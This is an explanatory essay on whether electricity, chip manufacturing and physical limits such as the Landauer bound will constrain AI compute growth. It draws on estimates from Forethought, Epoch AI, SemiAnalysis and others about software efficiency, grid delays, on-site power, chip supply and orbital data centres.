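The comparison also leaves out the speed and number of AIs. An AI as efficient as a brain but 30 times as fast would need 600 watts, or perhaps more, because fast hardware tends to use more energy per operation. The 8 billion human brains together use about 160 gigawatts, more than five times the power capacity of the AI chips sold through 2025. Even with brain-like efficiency, a company that wanted billions of artificial minds would have to build many power plants.

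Yudkowsky (2021) argued in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* that the brain's efficiency can't be used to predict when human-level AI will arrive. The roboticist Hans Moravec had estimated that the brain does about 10 trillion operations a second, and expected AI to match it around 2010, when supercomputers would be that fast. Yudkowsky replied that the same reasoning would predict AGI as soon as engineers could supply a computer with the brain's 20 watts. Computers use resources so differently from brains that neither figure shows when someone will know how to build AGI. He can therefore consistently treat the brain as evidence that an efficient general intelligence is possible, but not as evidence of when it will be built.

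### Forethought's estimate for software

Forethought's research note estimates that effective compute could still grow by about 24 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) before reaching physical limits if we use only energy captured on Earth, or 33 if we use all the Sun's energy. Software could add about 13 orders of magnitude and better chips about 6. Making more chips could add another 5 with energy captured on Earth, or 14 with all the Sun's energy.

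The software figure starts with human learning. A brain may do the equivalent of 10^15 FLOP per second, and 30 years is about 10^9 seconds, so a person learns with about 10^24 FLOP. Forethought assumed that OpenAI would train GPT-6 with 10^29 FLOP, repeating the growth from GPT-2 to GPT-4. If each of those FLOP were as useful as one in a brain, GPT-6 would need 100,000 times as much computation to learn as a person does, a gap of 5 orders of magnitude. Forethought then added 4 to 12 orders of magnitude for ways in which learning could become more efficient than in humans, and took the midpoint of the resulting range of 9 to 17.

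GPT-6 Astra now exists, and its training probably took closer to 1.4 × 10^27 FLOP. Under the same assumption about usefulness, the gap to human learning is about 3 orders of magnitude instead of 5.

The larger part of the estimate concerns improvements on human learning. Forethought's *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (2025) breaks this part down into seven factors.

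| Possible improvement on human learning | Estimated gain |
|---|---|
| More data, since a brain sees little for its number of connections | 10 to 100,000 times |
| Studying only relevant material, for more hours | 3 to 10 times |
| Better teaching material | 3 to 300 times |
| Freedom from biological constraints, such as slow signals | 3 to 100 times |
| Combining the traits of the ablest people | 3 to 10 times |
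| A better learning algorithm than evolution found | 3 to 30 times |
| Direct communication between copies, without language | 3 to 10 times |

Multiplying the low estimates for each factor gives about 7,000, and multiplying the high estimates gives about 9 × 10^13, or 4 to 14 orders of magnitude. Forethought lowered the upper end to 10 orders of magnitude because the result seemed extremely high and some factors may count the same gain twice.

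The widest range, for data, comes from a rule that language models train best on about 20 pieces of text for each weight. A brain has around 10^14 connections but, at one observation a second, takes in only about 10^9 pieces of data in 30 years, so by this rule it is badly undertrained. But as Forethought acknowledges, nobody knows whether the rule applies to brains. Several of the other ranges are little more than guesses. With the newer range and the smaller gap for Astra, the total falls from about 13 orders of magnitude to between 7 and 13.

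Even a correct total would not mean that human-level AI could be trained with that much less energy. Dividing 10^29 FLOP by 10^13 leaves 10^16, which one GB300 chip could do in two seconds at its rated speed. Forethought avoids this absurd conclusion by counting how much more capable a model could become with the same training compute. It expects much less room to cut compute while keeping capability the same. Its estimate therefore offers far less support for the idea that a company short of electricity could train the same model with less energy.

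### Forethought's estimate for chip production

Forethought estimated chip production by using energy as a stand-in for the number of chips. By its figures, data centres used 1–1.5% of the world's electricity and AI accounted for 10–20% of that, so AI used about 0.1–0.3% of the total. Forethought assumed that this share could grow a hundredfold, to 10–30%, and that solar power on Earth could increase the energy people capture by a factor of 3,000. Multiplying the two gives a factor of 300,000, which Forethought describes as about 5 orders of magnitude (it is closer to 5.5).

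AI has already used some of this room for growth. Epoch AI estimates that AI capacity was 30 gigawatts at the end of 2025, equivalent to about 0.9% of average world electricity use, which is about 3,500 gigawatts.

| Step | Forethought | With 30 gigawatts of AI capacity |
|---|---|---|
| AI's share of world electricity | 0.1–0.3% | 0.9% |
| Growth of that share to 10–30% | 100 times | 12 to 35 times |
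| Growth in energy capture on Earth | 3,000 times | 3,000 times |
| Total | 300,000 times | 35,000 to 105,000 times |

The remaining room for growth is smaller by a factor of 3 to 9. Only part of the difference comes from growth in AI's power use, because the two estimates measure different things. Forethought started from the electricity that data centres consumed, while Epoch AI added up the rated power of the chips sold and multiplied by 2.5 for cooling and other equipment. Its 30 gigawatts is the power needed if all the chips ran at full load. If they drew 60% of that on average, AI's share would be about 0.5%, and it could still grow 19 to 58 times.

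Growth from giving AI a larger share of the world's electricity could also run out soonest. Ostrovsky reports that the power requirements of data centres have roughly doubled every year. If AI capacity doubles every year from 30 gigawatts, it will equal 10% of today's world electricity use by mid-2029 and 30% by early 2031. After that, AI could grow much further only if the world generated more electricity.

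The factor of 3,000 is far more demanding. Applied to electricity, it means about 10^16 watts. Earth's surface receives roughly 9 × 10^16 watts of sunlight, so panels that convert a fifth of it would have to cover more than half the planet, including the oceans. The further 9 orders of magnitude would require capturing all the Sun's light. Physicists know the Sun's output well, so this part of the estimate is much more certain as physics than the part for software. But it doesn't explain where the chips and panels would come from, the same question Hossenfelder asked about robot factories.

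### Why a distant limit does not mean fast progress

World electricity supply would take about 200 years to grow 3,000-fold at 4% a year, but less than 12 years if it doubled annually. The physical limit is the same in both cases, but only the slower rate resembles what power companies have achieved worldwide.

Forethought calls its note rough and says it is less confident than usual in the methods and conclusions. It mentions diminishing returns as one reason progress might slow early.

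Forethought's later paper tries to estimate how fast software would progress once AI can do all the work of AI research. The result depends heavily on how many times software efficiency doubles each time research effort doubles. Progress accelerates if this number is above 1, because each improvement helps to produce the next one sooner, and slows if it is below 1. Forethought's middle estimate is 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6, and Forethought assumes that the number falls steadily to zero as software approaches its limit.

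The paper's middle estimates are a starting value of 1.2 and a limit 11 orders of magnitude away. With these estimates, the number drops below 1 after about 2 orders of magnitude, and progress would then begin to slow with about 9 still to go. So even in a model built to study explosive growth, most of the room for progress may remain when the acceleration ends.

The same model gives a 57% chance that at least three years of progress, at recent rates, would fit into one year, and an 18% chance that at least ten years would. Forethought warns readers to take at most one significant figure seriously. The forecast begins only once such an AI exists, so it can't show that efficiency will improve in time to relieve a power shortage in 2028.

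### Trask's argument about wasted computing

Better software can spread much faster than power plants or chip factories, because a company can install it the day after someone invents it. This is the central point of *GPU demand is (~1Mx) distorted by efficiency problems which are being solved*, an essay by Andrew Trask, who founded the open-source organisation OpenMined. He thinks forecasters of GPU demand mistake waste for need. By his definition, if a new algorithm gets the same result with a tenth of the compute, 90% of the compute the old one used was waste. He compares the industry to a household that keeps buying bigger furnaces until someone notices that every window is open.

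In his account, companies had good reasons to tolerate waste. A developer that can train a model in three months for $100 million or in eight months for $10 million may sensibly pay the extra $90 million to be first.

Trask compares GPT-3 to a librarian who reads every book in the building before saying each word of an answer, because GPT-3 used all its weights for each word or piece of a word it wrote. DeepSeek's models use only some sections of the network at a time, which Trask says reduces computation 25- to 50-fold. He estimates that a model that could go straight to the right "book" and "page" would reduce computation by a further factor of 4,000 to 39 million.

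He adds a factor of 10 to 40 because models are larger than their knowledge requires. He also imagines a small "cognitive core" that reasons well and looks up facts elsewhere, so that developers rarely need to train a new model from scratch. He assumes, using OpenAI as a guide, that training accounts for five sevenths of all compute, so removing it would cut the total by a factor of 3.5.

- Low estimate: 3.5 × 4,000 × 10 = 140,000
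- High estimate: 3.5 × 39 million × 40 = 5.46 billion

Most of this estimate comes from the library comparison. Trask divided the books in an average US library, and in the world, among DeepSeek's sections and assumed 100 to 300 pages per book. His ranges for books and pages multiply to between about 190,000 and 780 million, and he doesn't explain why he uses lower numbers. He describes the result as intuition, accurate to an order of magnitude at best. People can file knowledge by subject in a library, but that doesn't show that a model could answer a question from one page, and many questions need several subjects at once.

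Reducing the arithmetic might not reduce the number of GPUs needed by the same proportion, either. Chips run efficiently when many users share the same weights. If every question needs different weights, the chips spend more time waiting for memory. Trask recognises that GPUs are better suited to models that use all their weights, and expects analog computers to work better for models that use only some of them at a time.

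The factor for training matters least. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used only 10–15% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and others may divide their compute differently between training and other uses. Leaving out the training factor still gives a range of 40,000 to 1.56 billion.

Trask also saw a turn towards efficiency in GPT-5 because it used less training compute than GPT-4.5. Epoch AI pointed out that only the final training run used less. OpenAI's projected spending on compute for research and development rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, so the whole GPT-5 project probably used more. Epoch AI expected GPT-6 to need more training compute than GPT-4.5, and Astra's likely 1.4 × 10^27 FLOP fits that forecast.

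DeepSeek's saving is the closest thing to a test of Trask's prediction that published software could suddenly destroy demand for GPUs. It briefly shocked the stock market, but companies kept buying chips. Epoch AI finds that the world's inference capacity is more than tripling each year, and Ostrovsky reports that larger models and more customers have outweighed efficiency savings.

Trask's case is stronger as an argument about what AI will be able to do, because a company can use a gain in efficiency to build a better model instead of buying fewer chips. A forecaster who assumed that software would not improve would be right that power is scarce but would still underestimate how capable the models trained with it will be.

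## The case that shortages of power and chips delay AI but do not cap it

Companies have used more efficient software to build better models and have kept buying chips, so their need for power keeps growing. Some analysts expect them to get that power, though later and at a higher price than they would like.

In Epoch AI's *Is almost everyone wrong about America's AI power problem?* (December 2025), Anson Ho, Yafah Edelman, Josh You and Jean-Stanislas Denain argued a version of this view, that power is less of a bottleneck than people think. Epoch AI's emphasis had changed since August 2024, when its researchers expected power to be the first constraint on AI and chip manufacturing the second. PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030* reports another Epoch AI finding in line with that earlier view, that companies could probably get enough chips and capital but might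 run short of power.

Operators who are prepared to pay for chips will probably be able to pay for power, as Ostrovsky summarises the argument. A company that spends tens of billions of dollars on chips can pay far more for electricity than a factory or a household can, so it can afford sources that other buyers would reject, such as gas generators beside the data centre or solar panels with large batteries. It can also agree to use less power when the grid is short of it.

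### What electricity costs compared with chips

Asterisk's *Can We Build a Five Gigawatt Data Center?* puts the cost of a one-gigawatt site at about $10 billion for the building and $20 billion for the chips. Suppose the chips last five years and the building lasts twenty. At full power, the site uses 8.76 billion kilowatt-hours a year, and 10 cents per kilowatt-hour is a plausible price for a large buyer.

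| Yearly cost | Power at 10 cents | Power at 20 cents |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | $4.0 billion | $4.0 billion |
| Building | $0.5 billion | $0.5 billion |
| Electricity | $0.9 billion | $1.8 billion |
| Total | $5.4 billion | $6.3 billion |

Electricity makes up 16% of the total, so doubling its price makes the site 16% more expensive to own and run. The price would have to rise about fivefold, to 51 cents, before electricity cost as much as the chips and building together. Including interest, staff and repairs, which the total leaves out, would make electricity's share smaller. Asterisk's figures are also older than the GB300, and if the chips for a gigawatt now cost $40 billion, electricity's share falls to 9%.

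Waiting for power costs much more than overpaying for it. With a five-year life, $20 billion of chips loses about $330 million in value each month, even in a warehouse, while a month's electricity costs $73 million. Lost sales can be even larger. *US Grid Constraints*, a SemiAnalysis report by Eliahou Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues (2026), estimates that Anthropic earns tens of billions of dollars a year per gigawatt. At $10 billion a year, one extra month of operation brings in roughly the cost of a year's electricity.

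This shows what one company would pay, not how much all of them can get. If ten companies bid for one turbine, the price rises and nine of them still go without. Higher prices increase supply only once manufacturers respond by making more turbines.

The argument also assumes that companies can keep paying for the chips. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers* page, an August 2026 study of Anthropic's expansion found that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. But in June, Epoch AI projected that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026. After that, growth would depend on lenders and shareholders as well as the companies' own willingness to pay.

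### Gas and solar power at the site

A company that cannot wait for the grid can generate its own electricity, which the industry calls "behind-the-meter" power. xAI used gas turbines to bring a 140-megawatt data centre online in 122 days.

Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues expect on-site generation to power well over half of new US data centres from 2028. Companies planning it mostly expect to start their generators in 2027 or 2028, while dates for grid connections often slip towards 2030. The SemiAnalysis team describes utilities that promise 500 megawatts for 2027 and later move the date to 2029, often without paying a penalty.

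Big gas turbines are themselves scarce, but fuel cells and piston engines can replace them. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues report that makers of these machines, including Bloom Energy, Bergen Engines and Wärtsilä, entered the market quickly, and that getting around the shortage at the two main turbine makers "proved far easier than many had feared". This is good evidence for the cost-share argument, because the machines were on sale before the AI boom and became attractive to data centres when speed began to matter more than fuel economy.

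Reliability used to be the main objection to on-site power. When one plant on a grid fails, hundreds of others can make up the shortfall, but an isolated site needs its own spares. AI companies have reduced this cost by accepting more interruptions. Meta designs many of the AI data centres it builds for itself for 99% availability, or up to 88 hours of downtime a year, with no backup generators. Leaving out the generators saves about $1 million per megawatt, or $1 billion at a one-gigawatt site.

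Solar power is harder to use alone. Panels in a sunny place average about 20% of their rated output over the year, so a steady gigawatt requires about 5 gigawatts of panels. Covering most nights might take 18 gigawatt-hours of batteries. If panels cost $1 per watt installed and batteries $150 per kilowatt-hour, the system would cost $7.7 billion, a quarter of the price of the whole site. By replacing an annual electricity bill of $0.9 billion, it would pay for itself in about nine years, before interest.

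That is affordable for an AI company, but it doesn't provide power through a cloudy week. Ostrovsky points out that batteries currently run down after a few hours. A site could keep gas engines for bad weather and use solar power to save fuel, but the company would have to pay for both.

Adding solar power to the public grid also helps less as more of it arrives. Works in Progress reports that peak solar output in Texas grew from 4 gigawatts in December 2020 to 29.8 gigawatts in September 2025. Over roughly the same period, the value of electricity at 1 p.m. fell from 93% to 39% of its value in the most expensive hour. Batteries can move cheap midday power into the evening, but they have diminishing returns too. Once a grid has enough four-hour batteries to cover short shortages, the remaining risk comes from longer ones. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues say that in some congested parts of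 Texas, planners now count new solar plants as adding no dependable capacity.

### Cutting back when the grid is short

Grid operators build for the worst hours of the year, such as a very hot afternoon in Texas, so some power plants stand idle for most of the year. A new data centre needs new plants mainly because everyone assumes it will run at full power during those hours. If it can cut back during those hours, it can use the spare capacity for the rest of the year.

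Tyler Norris and colleagues at Duke University estimated this spare capacity in February 2025. They found that US grids could take on 76 gigawatts of new demand if the new users gave up 0.25% of their yearly energy use, equivalent to switching off for 22 hours a year. Giving up 0.5% would make room for 98 gigawatts. The cuts would average about two hours each. Dean Ball promoted the idea in his newsletter Hyperdimensional as a way to "pull gigawatts out of thin air".

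The direct cost to an AI company is small. Losing 0.25% of the output of a site that costs $5.4 billion a year wastes about $13 million. The operator could pause training, answer users more slowly, or send their requests to another region. It could also buy batteries. At $150 per kilowatt-hour, a battery that runs a one-gigawatt site for two hours costs $300 million, or 1% of the price of the site.

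But a heat wave may bring several cuts in a row that are longer than average, with little time to recharge in between. A battery large enough to cover all 22 hours at once would cost $3.3 billion, so an operator would probably accept some lost computing instead.

Customers' expectations are another obstacle. According to Goldman Sachs' *Bridging the Gap*, the most common standard for data centres allows 1.6 hours of downtime a year, and a stricter one allows 26 minutes at twice the cost. The loosest standard allows about 29 hours, and a site without batteries would use up most of that on the power cuts it had agreed to with the grid, before any breakdowns. A hospital could not run its records system this way, but a training run can save its progress and stop. Meta's target of 99% availability would allow four times the cuts in the Duke estimate.

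The grid poses harder problems. The Duke estimate deals with generating capacity, but a particular site may still need a new power line or transformer. Much of the capacity appears to be spare in mild seasons, but power plants need those seasons for maintenance. Grid operators also have to trust data centres to cut back during a shortage, because a gigawatt that stays on could cause blackouts for everyone else. Ostrovsky says that if flexible demand were easy, data centres would already be using it.

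eWeek's *AI Data Center Power Demand Is Testing the Grid* reports a more cautious conclusion from an advisory board to the US energy secretary. Operators can move some AI work between regions to relieve a strained grid, but they will still need dependable power. Flexible demand is probably best understood as a way to connect a site several years sooner, while the utility builds the plants and lines to supply it fully.

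### Delays and opposition in 2026

The US grid had little spare dependable capacity by 2026. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues expect that by 2027 the national capacity grid operators can count on will fall short of peak demand plus required reserves. They forecast 21 gigawatts of new data centres in 2026 alone, but about 15 gigawatts a year of new dependable capacity, which must also serve factories and homes.

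PJM, which runs the grid across much of the mid-Atlantic and Midwest, secured a reserve for 2027–28 of 14.4% above expected demand, about 6.5 gigawatts short of its 20% target. This doesn't contradict the Duke estimate, because the shortfall is at peak demand, and Norris and his colleagues counted users who would draw less power from the grid at those times.

PJM's main problem is now getting projects built after they clear the queue for studies. About 57 gigawatts of projects have passed that stage. But since 2020, developers have abandoned about 24 gigawatts of projects that already had signed connection agreements, mostly because they could not get permits, equipment or finance.

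Waits for equipment have grown too, though estimates differ. *The Great Power Up*, from the law firm Foley & Lardner, gives typical ranges for how long buyers wait. *Power Is the First AI Policy*, from the New York University research institute DRI, gives a longer wait for transformers, which change voltage between power lines and the equipment they serve.

| Equipment | Foley & Lardner | Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues | NYU DRI |
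|---|---|---|---|
| Large gas turbines | 2–4 years | 3–4 years | – |
| Piston engines | 1–3 years | – | – |
| Transformers | 1–3 years | 3–4 years, for those at power plants | 4–5 years |

Before the boom, a turbine or a power-plant transformer took about 18 months to arrive. The ranges for delivery times probably differ because transformers come in many sizes and some buyers reserved places in the queue early. According to all three sources, a company ordering its first large transformer now may wait longer than it takes to build the data centre.

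NYU DRI also reports that nearly half of the 12 gigawatts of US data centre capacity planned for 2026 faces delay or cancellation, and that the utility AEP Ohio has stopped connecting new data centres. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues, who sell forecasts to the industry, call headlines about delays "often overblown". The two sources must be counting different sets of projects, since the first has 12 gigawatts planned for the year and the second has 21 gigawatts arriving. A count that combines delays with cancellations is also weak evidence of a ceiling, because it includes sites that will still open, only later.

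Meta avoided the grid in Ohio by designing a campus that will never connect to PJM. TechRepublic's *Will AI Data Centers Overwhelm the Power Grid?* (2026) finds that the country generates enough electricity overall, but that local shortages appear where data centres arrive faster than power lines and plants. Developers can respond by building elsewhere if the neighbours there agree.

Latitude Media cites a count by the research firm Data Center Watch of at least 16 data center projects, worth a total of $64 billion, that local officials delayed or blocked because of opposition. At $30 billion per gigawatt, those projects amount to only about 2 gigawatts. But officials in Georgia, Illinois, Tennessee, Missouri and Idaho have also turned to moratoria, which stop projects before anyone proposes them, and a count of blocked projects would not include projects that were never proposed.

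Rising bills could strengthen the opposition. Ostrovsky reports that wholesale electricity prices in mid-Atlantic and Midwestern states were 76% higher in early 2026 than a year before, and that an independent monitor attributed up to a quarter of the rise to data centres. This is a weakness in the cost-share argument. An AI company can easily outbid other users for electricity, but those users vote, and they can stop it from building no matter how much it is willing to pay.

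In its November 2026 *World Energy Outlook*, the International Energy Agency found that slow grid connections and shortages of power equipment, memory and chip packaging are holding back data centres, according to Asianet Newsable. Planned projects in Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland far exceed what local grids can support, and the agency expects some will never be built. It still projects that data centres will double their electricity use by 2030.

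### Growth at the largest sites

The largest sites have kept growing, which suggests that these shortages are not yet imposing a ceiling. The record for computing equipment at a single site rose from 237 megawatts in August 2024 to 946 megawatts in June 2026. Epoch AI estimates that the record has grown about 2.3-fold a year, through a period when developers were already complaining about the grid.

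Growth looks slower over the next few years. Epoch AI identified five planned sites that should break the record by mid-2028. The two due by early 2027 roughly follow the trend, but the three due in 2028 have about half the power it predicts. A line fitted separately to the planned sites rises 1.5-fold a year, doubling every 20 months.

Epoch AI treats this as weak evidence of a slowdown. The trend comes from only six records, and in two of those the New Carlisle site broke its own record. Epoch's power estimates can be wrong by a factor of 1.4 and its dates by six months. Developers may also finish a site they have barely started sooner than expected, since the largest sites can go from empty land to operation in under two years.

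If the slowdown is real and the largest site's power grows 1.5-fold a year from the 2,263 megawatts that Epoch AI expects at Microsoft's Fairwater site in May 2028, it would reach 10 gigawatts in early 2032. At 2.3-fold a year from the June 2026 record, it would get there in spring 2029. A shortage that delays growth by nearly three years matters a great deal to a forecast for 2030, but much less to one for 2040.

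Better chips make up for some of the shortfall in power. Epoch AI found that the record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months, or grown about 3.3-fold a year. Power grew 2.3-fold a year, so capacity per unit of power rose about 1.4-fold, which matches the 40% yearly improvement in the efficiency of leading chips. The largest site planned for the start of 2028, Meta's Hyperion, would have about 70% of the computing capacity that this trend predicts, a smaller shortfall than the one in power.

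Developers can also split a training run across several sites. The largest US power plant can generate about 7 gigawatts, and Ostrovsky notes that a leading training run could need 10 gigawatts by the end of the decade. In October 2025, Jaime Sevilla and Anton Troynikov of Epoch AI outlined a 10-gigawatt training run spread over a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart. They expected developers to build sites of several gigawatts first, presumably because a single site is simpler to run.

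### Why larger projects take longer

Epoch AI argued in 2025 that even a company with unlimited credit may slow down as its projects get larger. Edelman helped write both this argument and the article on why power doesn't stop growth. The two are compatible, because the first gives a reason other than power for expecting growth to slow.

In this argument, investors are unlikely to pay for a thousand times more computing all at once, because nobody knows how much money it would earn. They would rather pay for ten times more, see what it earns and then decide about the next tenfold increase. How fast computing grows therefore depends on how long each step takes, from the decision to build until the resulting model is on sale.

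Larger steps run into slower kinds of construction:

| What the company has to do | Its investment in computing | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rent GPUs | Under $30 million | About zero |
| Buy GPUs | $30 million to $1 billion | Half a year |
| Build a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Build a very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Have a chip factory upgraded | $30 billion | 2 years |
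| Have a new leading-edge chip factory built | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

Epoch AI's best guess was that each tenfold increase in computing adds about a year to the lead time. OpenAI then had about $15 billion worth of computing equipment, and the value was growing 2.2-fold a year. At that pace it would own a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but longer lead times would postpone this to about 2035. Epoch AI said the effect could be half as large.

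Two of the essay's examples now offer a small test. Crusoe, the developer of OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, aimed for 1.2 gigawatts by 2026. In November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the site had 824 megawatts of computing equipment, or about 1 to 1.15 gigawatts including cooling, so Crusoe was close to its target. The essay dated Meta's Hyperion to late 2029 or 2030. Epoch AI now expects more than 1.6 gigawatts there in 2028, at least a year sooner.

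Investors have also been less cautious than the argument assumes. US investment in AI data centres and their equipment doubled from 0.7% of GDP to 1.4% in early 2026, and companies began many of these projects before they knew what the previous ones could earn. This removes the wait between steps, but a disappointing year could also stop several steps at once.

The lead-time argument may still prove right about the larger steps. Data centres can open one building at a time, which shortens the wait for the first results, but a chip factory produces nothing until it is nearly complete. Epoch AI also sees a shortfall among the sites planned for 2028, which is what longer lead times would produce.

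### Progress towards the 2024 forecast

In August 2024, Epoch AI forecast that by 2030 developers would be able to do training runs of about 2 × 10^29 FLOP and would have single sites of 1 to 5 gigawatts. The New Carlisle site passed one gigawatt, the low end of that range, in 2026.

Training runs are further from the forecast. GPT-6 Astra probably took about 1.4 × 10^27 FLOP, and the forecast is for about 140 times as much. If training compute keeps growing 4.2-fold a year, it will reach that level in early 2030. If it grows only through the added power at sites planned for 2028 and a 40% yearly gain in chip efficiency, it will rise 2.1-fold a year and reach that level in 2033.

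The slower estimate may be too pessimistic for the next year or two. In 100 days, a one-gigawatt site could do about three times the computation used to train Astra. Developers can therefore train larger models by giving training a larger share of the chips they already have. Epoch AI made the same point in its lead-time essay and expected this to keep training compute growing about fivefold a year for another one to two years. After that, training compute can grow only as fast as the stock of chips.

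The forecast run would also be ten times larger than 2 × 10^28 FLOP, the size at which present chips begin to spend more time moving data than calculating, so more power alone would not be enough to run it efficiently.

### Chip manufacturing as a tighter limit

The cost-share argument is much weaker for chips than for power, because chips are most of the cost. In the calculation for a one-gigawatt site, doubling the price of electricity raises the total yearly cost by 16%, while doubling the price of chips raises it by 74%. A company can easily absorb the first increase, but the second could lead it to build a much smaller site.

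Chips also have fewer substitutes. A company that cannot get a gas turbine can buy engines, fuel cells or solar panels from dozens of manufacturers. Leading AI chips come mostly from one company, TSMC in Taiwan, which relies on equipment from the Dutch company ASML. Epoch AI estimates that this equipment takes 12 to 18 months to deliver and that upgrading a whole factory takes about two years.

Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues expect US data centres to be adding 84 gigawatts of capacity a year by 2030. An AI chip like the GB300 uses 2.1 to 3.4 kilowatts, including its share of other equipment, so filling all of that capacity with such chips would take about 25 to 40 million of them that year. Each contains two large pieces of silicon, each about the size of the single piece in the older H100. TSMC made 1 to 2 million H100s in 2024, so its output of such pieces would have to rise 25- to 80-fold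 in six years, or about 1.7- to 2.1-fold every year.

TSMC can achieve part of this by upgrading existing factories and switching them to AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that new factories take four to five years, so chipmakers would have to decide by about 2026 to build one that supplies chips in 2030. If they doubt that demand will last and build too few, spending more in 2029 will not produce the missing chips by 2030. Factories can catch up later, but the supply of chips responds to money more slowly than the supply of power does.

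After making a processor, manufacturers also have to join it to stacks of fast memory on a shared base, a step called advanced packaging. A shortage of either memory or packaging therefore delays the use of finished processors. The International Energy Agency's mention of both suggests that by late 2026 parts of the chip supply chain were already a main bottleneck alongside power, and that a company with spare electricity could still be short of working chips.

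Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, shows how much a developer's chips can affect the power it needs. The site uses Huawei's own Ascend chips, and Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that it had 7% of the computing capacity of xAI's Colossus 2. Earlier in the year, Horinger had about 150 megawatts of computing equipment, or 16% of Colossus 2's power in June. The dates don't match exactly, but the figures suggest that Huawei gets roughly half as much computing from each megawatt as xAI does, so a developer with only Huawei's chips would need about twice the power to keep up.

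### Data centres in orbit

Some companies hope to avoid grids and neighbours by putting data centres in space. In the right orbit, solar panels receive sunlight almost all the time, so a data centre needs few batteries. SpaceX, which now owns xAI, asked US regulators in January 2026 for permission to launch up to a million data-centre satellites. Google plans to launch two test satellites with the satellite company Planet in early 2027. The start-up Starcloud put one NVIDIA H100 chip into orbit in November 2025.

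Heat is the usual objection, because space has no air or water to carry it away. A satellite can only radiate its heat, and the amount depends on the temperature and area of its radiators:

**heat radiated per square metre = emissivity × 5.67 × 10^-8 × temperature^4**

A radiator panel at 60°C (333 kelvins) with an emissivity of 0.9, meaning it radiates 90% as much as a perfect radiator, emits about 630 watts per square metre from each side, or 1,250 from both. A gigawatt would need about 0.8 square kilometres of radiators, and somewhat more in practice because they also absorb heat from the Sun and the Earth. The solar panels would be larger, covering 3.3 square kilometres at 300 watts per square metre. So physical law does not prevent cooling at this scale, but the radiators add to the weight that rockets have to lift.

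If the whole system weighs 20 kilograms per kilowatt, a gigawatt would weigh 20,000 tonnes and take 200 flights of a rocket that lifts 100 tonnes. At $1,500 per kilogram, roughly the list price for a fully loaded Falcon Heavy, the launches would cost $30 billion, as much as an entire site on the ground. Google's researchers think the price could fall to $200 per kilogram by the mid-2030s. The launches would then cost $4 billion, or $0.8 billion a year if the satellites last five years, which is about the same as the electricity bill on the ground.

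Cheap sunlight is a poor reason to put a data centre in orbit. Even free electricity would save only 16% of the yearly cost of the site on the ground, and technicians could not easily replace a failed chip there. Speed would be a better reason if waits for power on the ground became long enough and rockets cheap enough. Neither had happened on the necessary scale by late 2026, and the largest current and planned sites in Epoch AI's November ranking, which runs to 2028, are all on the ground. An orbital data centre would also need chips from the same factories as sites on the ground, so it would not relieve a shortage of chips.

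## How far computer chips are from the least energy physics allows

A company that can't get more power can still do more computing if its chips use less energy per operation. Estimates of how much more efficient chips could become range from about 200 times to several million times. They differ mainly because the low estimates assume today's kind of transistor, while the high ones assume little beyond the laws of physics.

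### The Landauer limit

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that a computer must release heat whenever it erases information. A one-bit memory can be in two states, 0 or 1. To erase the bit, the computer sets the memory to 0 whatever it held before, which leaves one possible state. The memory's entropy is k × ln(number of possible states), where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin. Erasing the bit therefore lowers the entropy from k ln 2 to zero.

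Under the second law of thermodynamics, total entropy cannot fall, so the surroundings have to gain at least k ln 2. They gain entropy by absorbing heat, and the gain equals the heat divided by their temperature T. This gives the Landauer limit:

**heat released per erased bit ≥ k × T × ln 2**

At room temperature, about 300 kelvins, the limit is 1.38 × 10^-23 × 300 × 0.693, or 2.9 × 10^-21 joules, so one joule can erase at most 3.5 × 10^20 bits. The derivation doesn't depend on transistors or any other device, so this is a law limit.

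Physicists first tested Landauer's principle half a century after he proposed it, in *Experimental verification of Landauer's principle linking information and thermodynamics* (2012). They stored one bit in the position of a microscopic bead in liquid, using laser light to create two places where the bead could rest, one for 0 and one for 1. *Information and thermodynamics* (Bérut, Petrosyan and Ciliberto, 2015) reports that erasing the bit more slowly released less heat, until the average levelled off at the Landauer limit.

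Barros, Whitelam and colleagues (2026), in *Work as a function of protocol duration for the efficient erasure*, used a tiny vibrating lever as the memory. With erasures lasting about a fifth of a second, the group has come within 1% of the limit of 0.69 kT. Faster erasure takes more work, rising to about 1.1 kT, or 60% above the limit, when the erasure lasts only ten vibrations of the lever (nine thousandths of a second). These figures count the work done on the lever and leave out the energy used by the instruments that control it.

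A transistor switches in about 100 picoseconds, roughly 100 million times faster than the lever. Smaller devices also settle faster, so the lever's timings don't apply to chips, but chips still face the trade-off between speed and heat. *Learning optimal erasure of a Static Random Access Memory* (2024) studies this trade-off in the type of memory used inside processors.

The Landauer limit is proportional to temperature, so cooling a computer seems to let it use less energy than the limit at room temperature. Fridman, Keren and colleagues (2026), in *Approaching Landauer's limit in a single superconducting vortex memory bit*, stored a bit in the position of a tiny magnetic whirlpool in a superconductor. According to Amir (2026), in *'Remarkably close to the minimum permitted by physics'*, flipping the bit takes an estimated five times the Landauer limit at -269°C, or about 2 × 10^-22 joules.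 This is well below the room-temperature limit.

But a refrigerator has to pump the heat back up to room temperature. Even a perfect one would use about 71 joules to remove each joule from something that cold, and real ones use more. With a perfect refrigerator, the total is 1.4 × 10^-20 joules, five times the room-temperature limit, so cooling does not get around that limit. Superconducting chips could still use less energy than today's, but Amir notes that refrigeration considerably reduces a claimed million-fold advantage.

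### Forethought's estimate for chips

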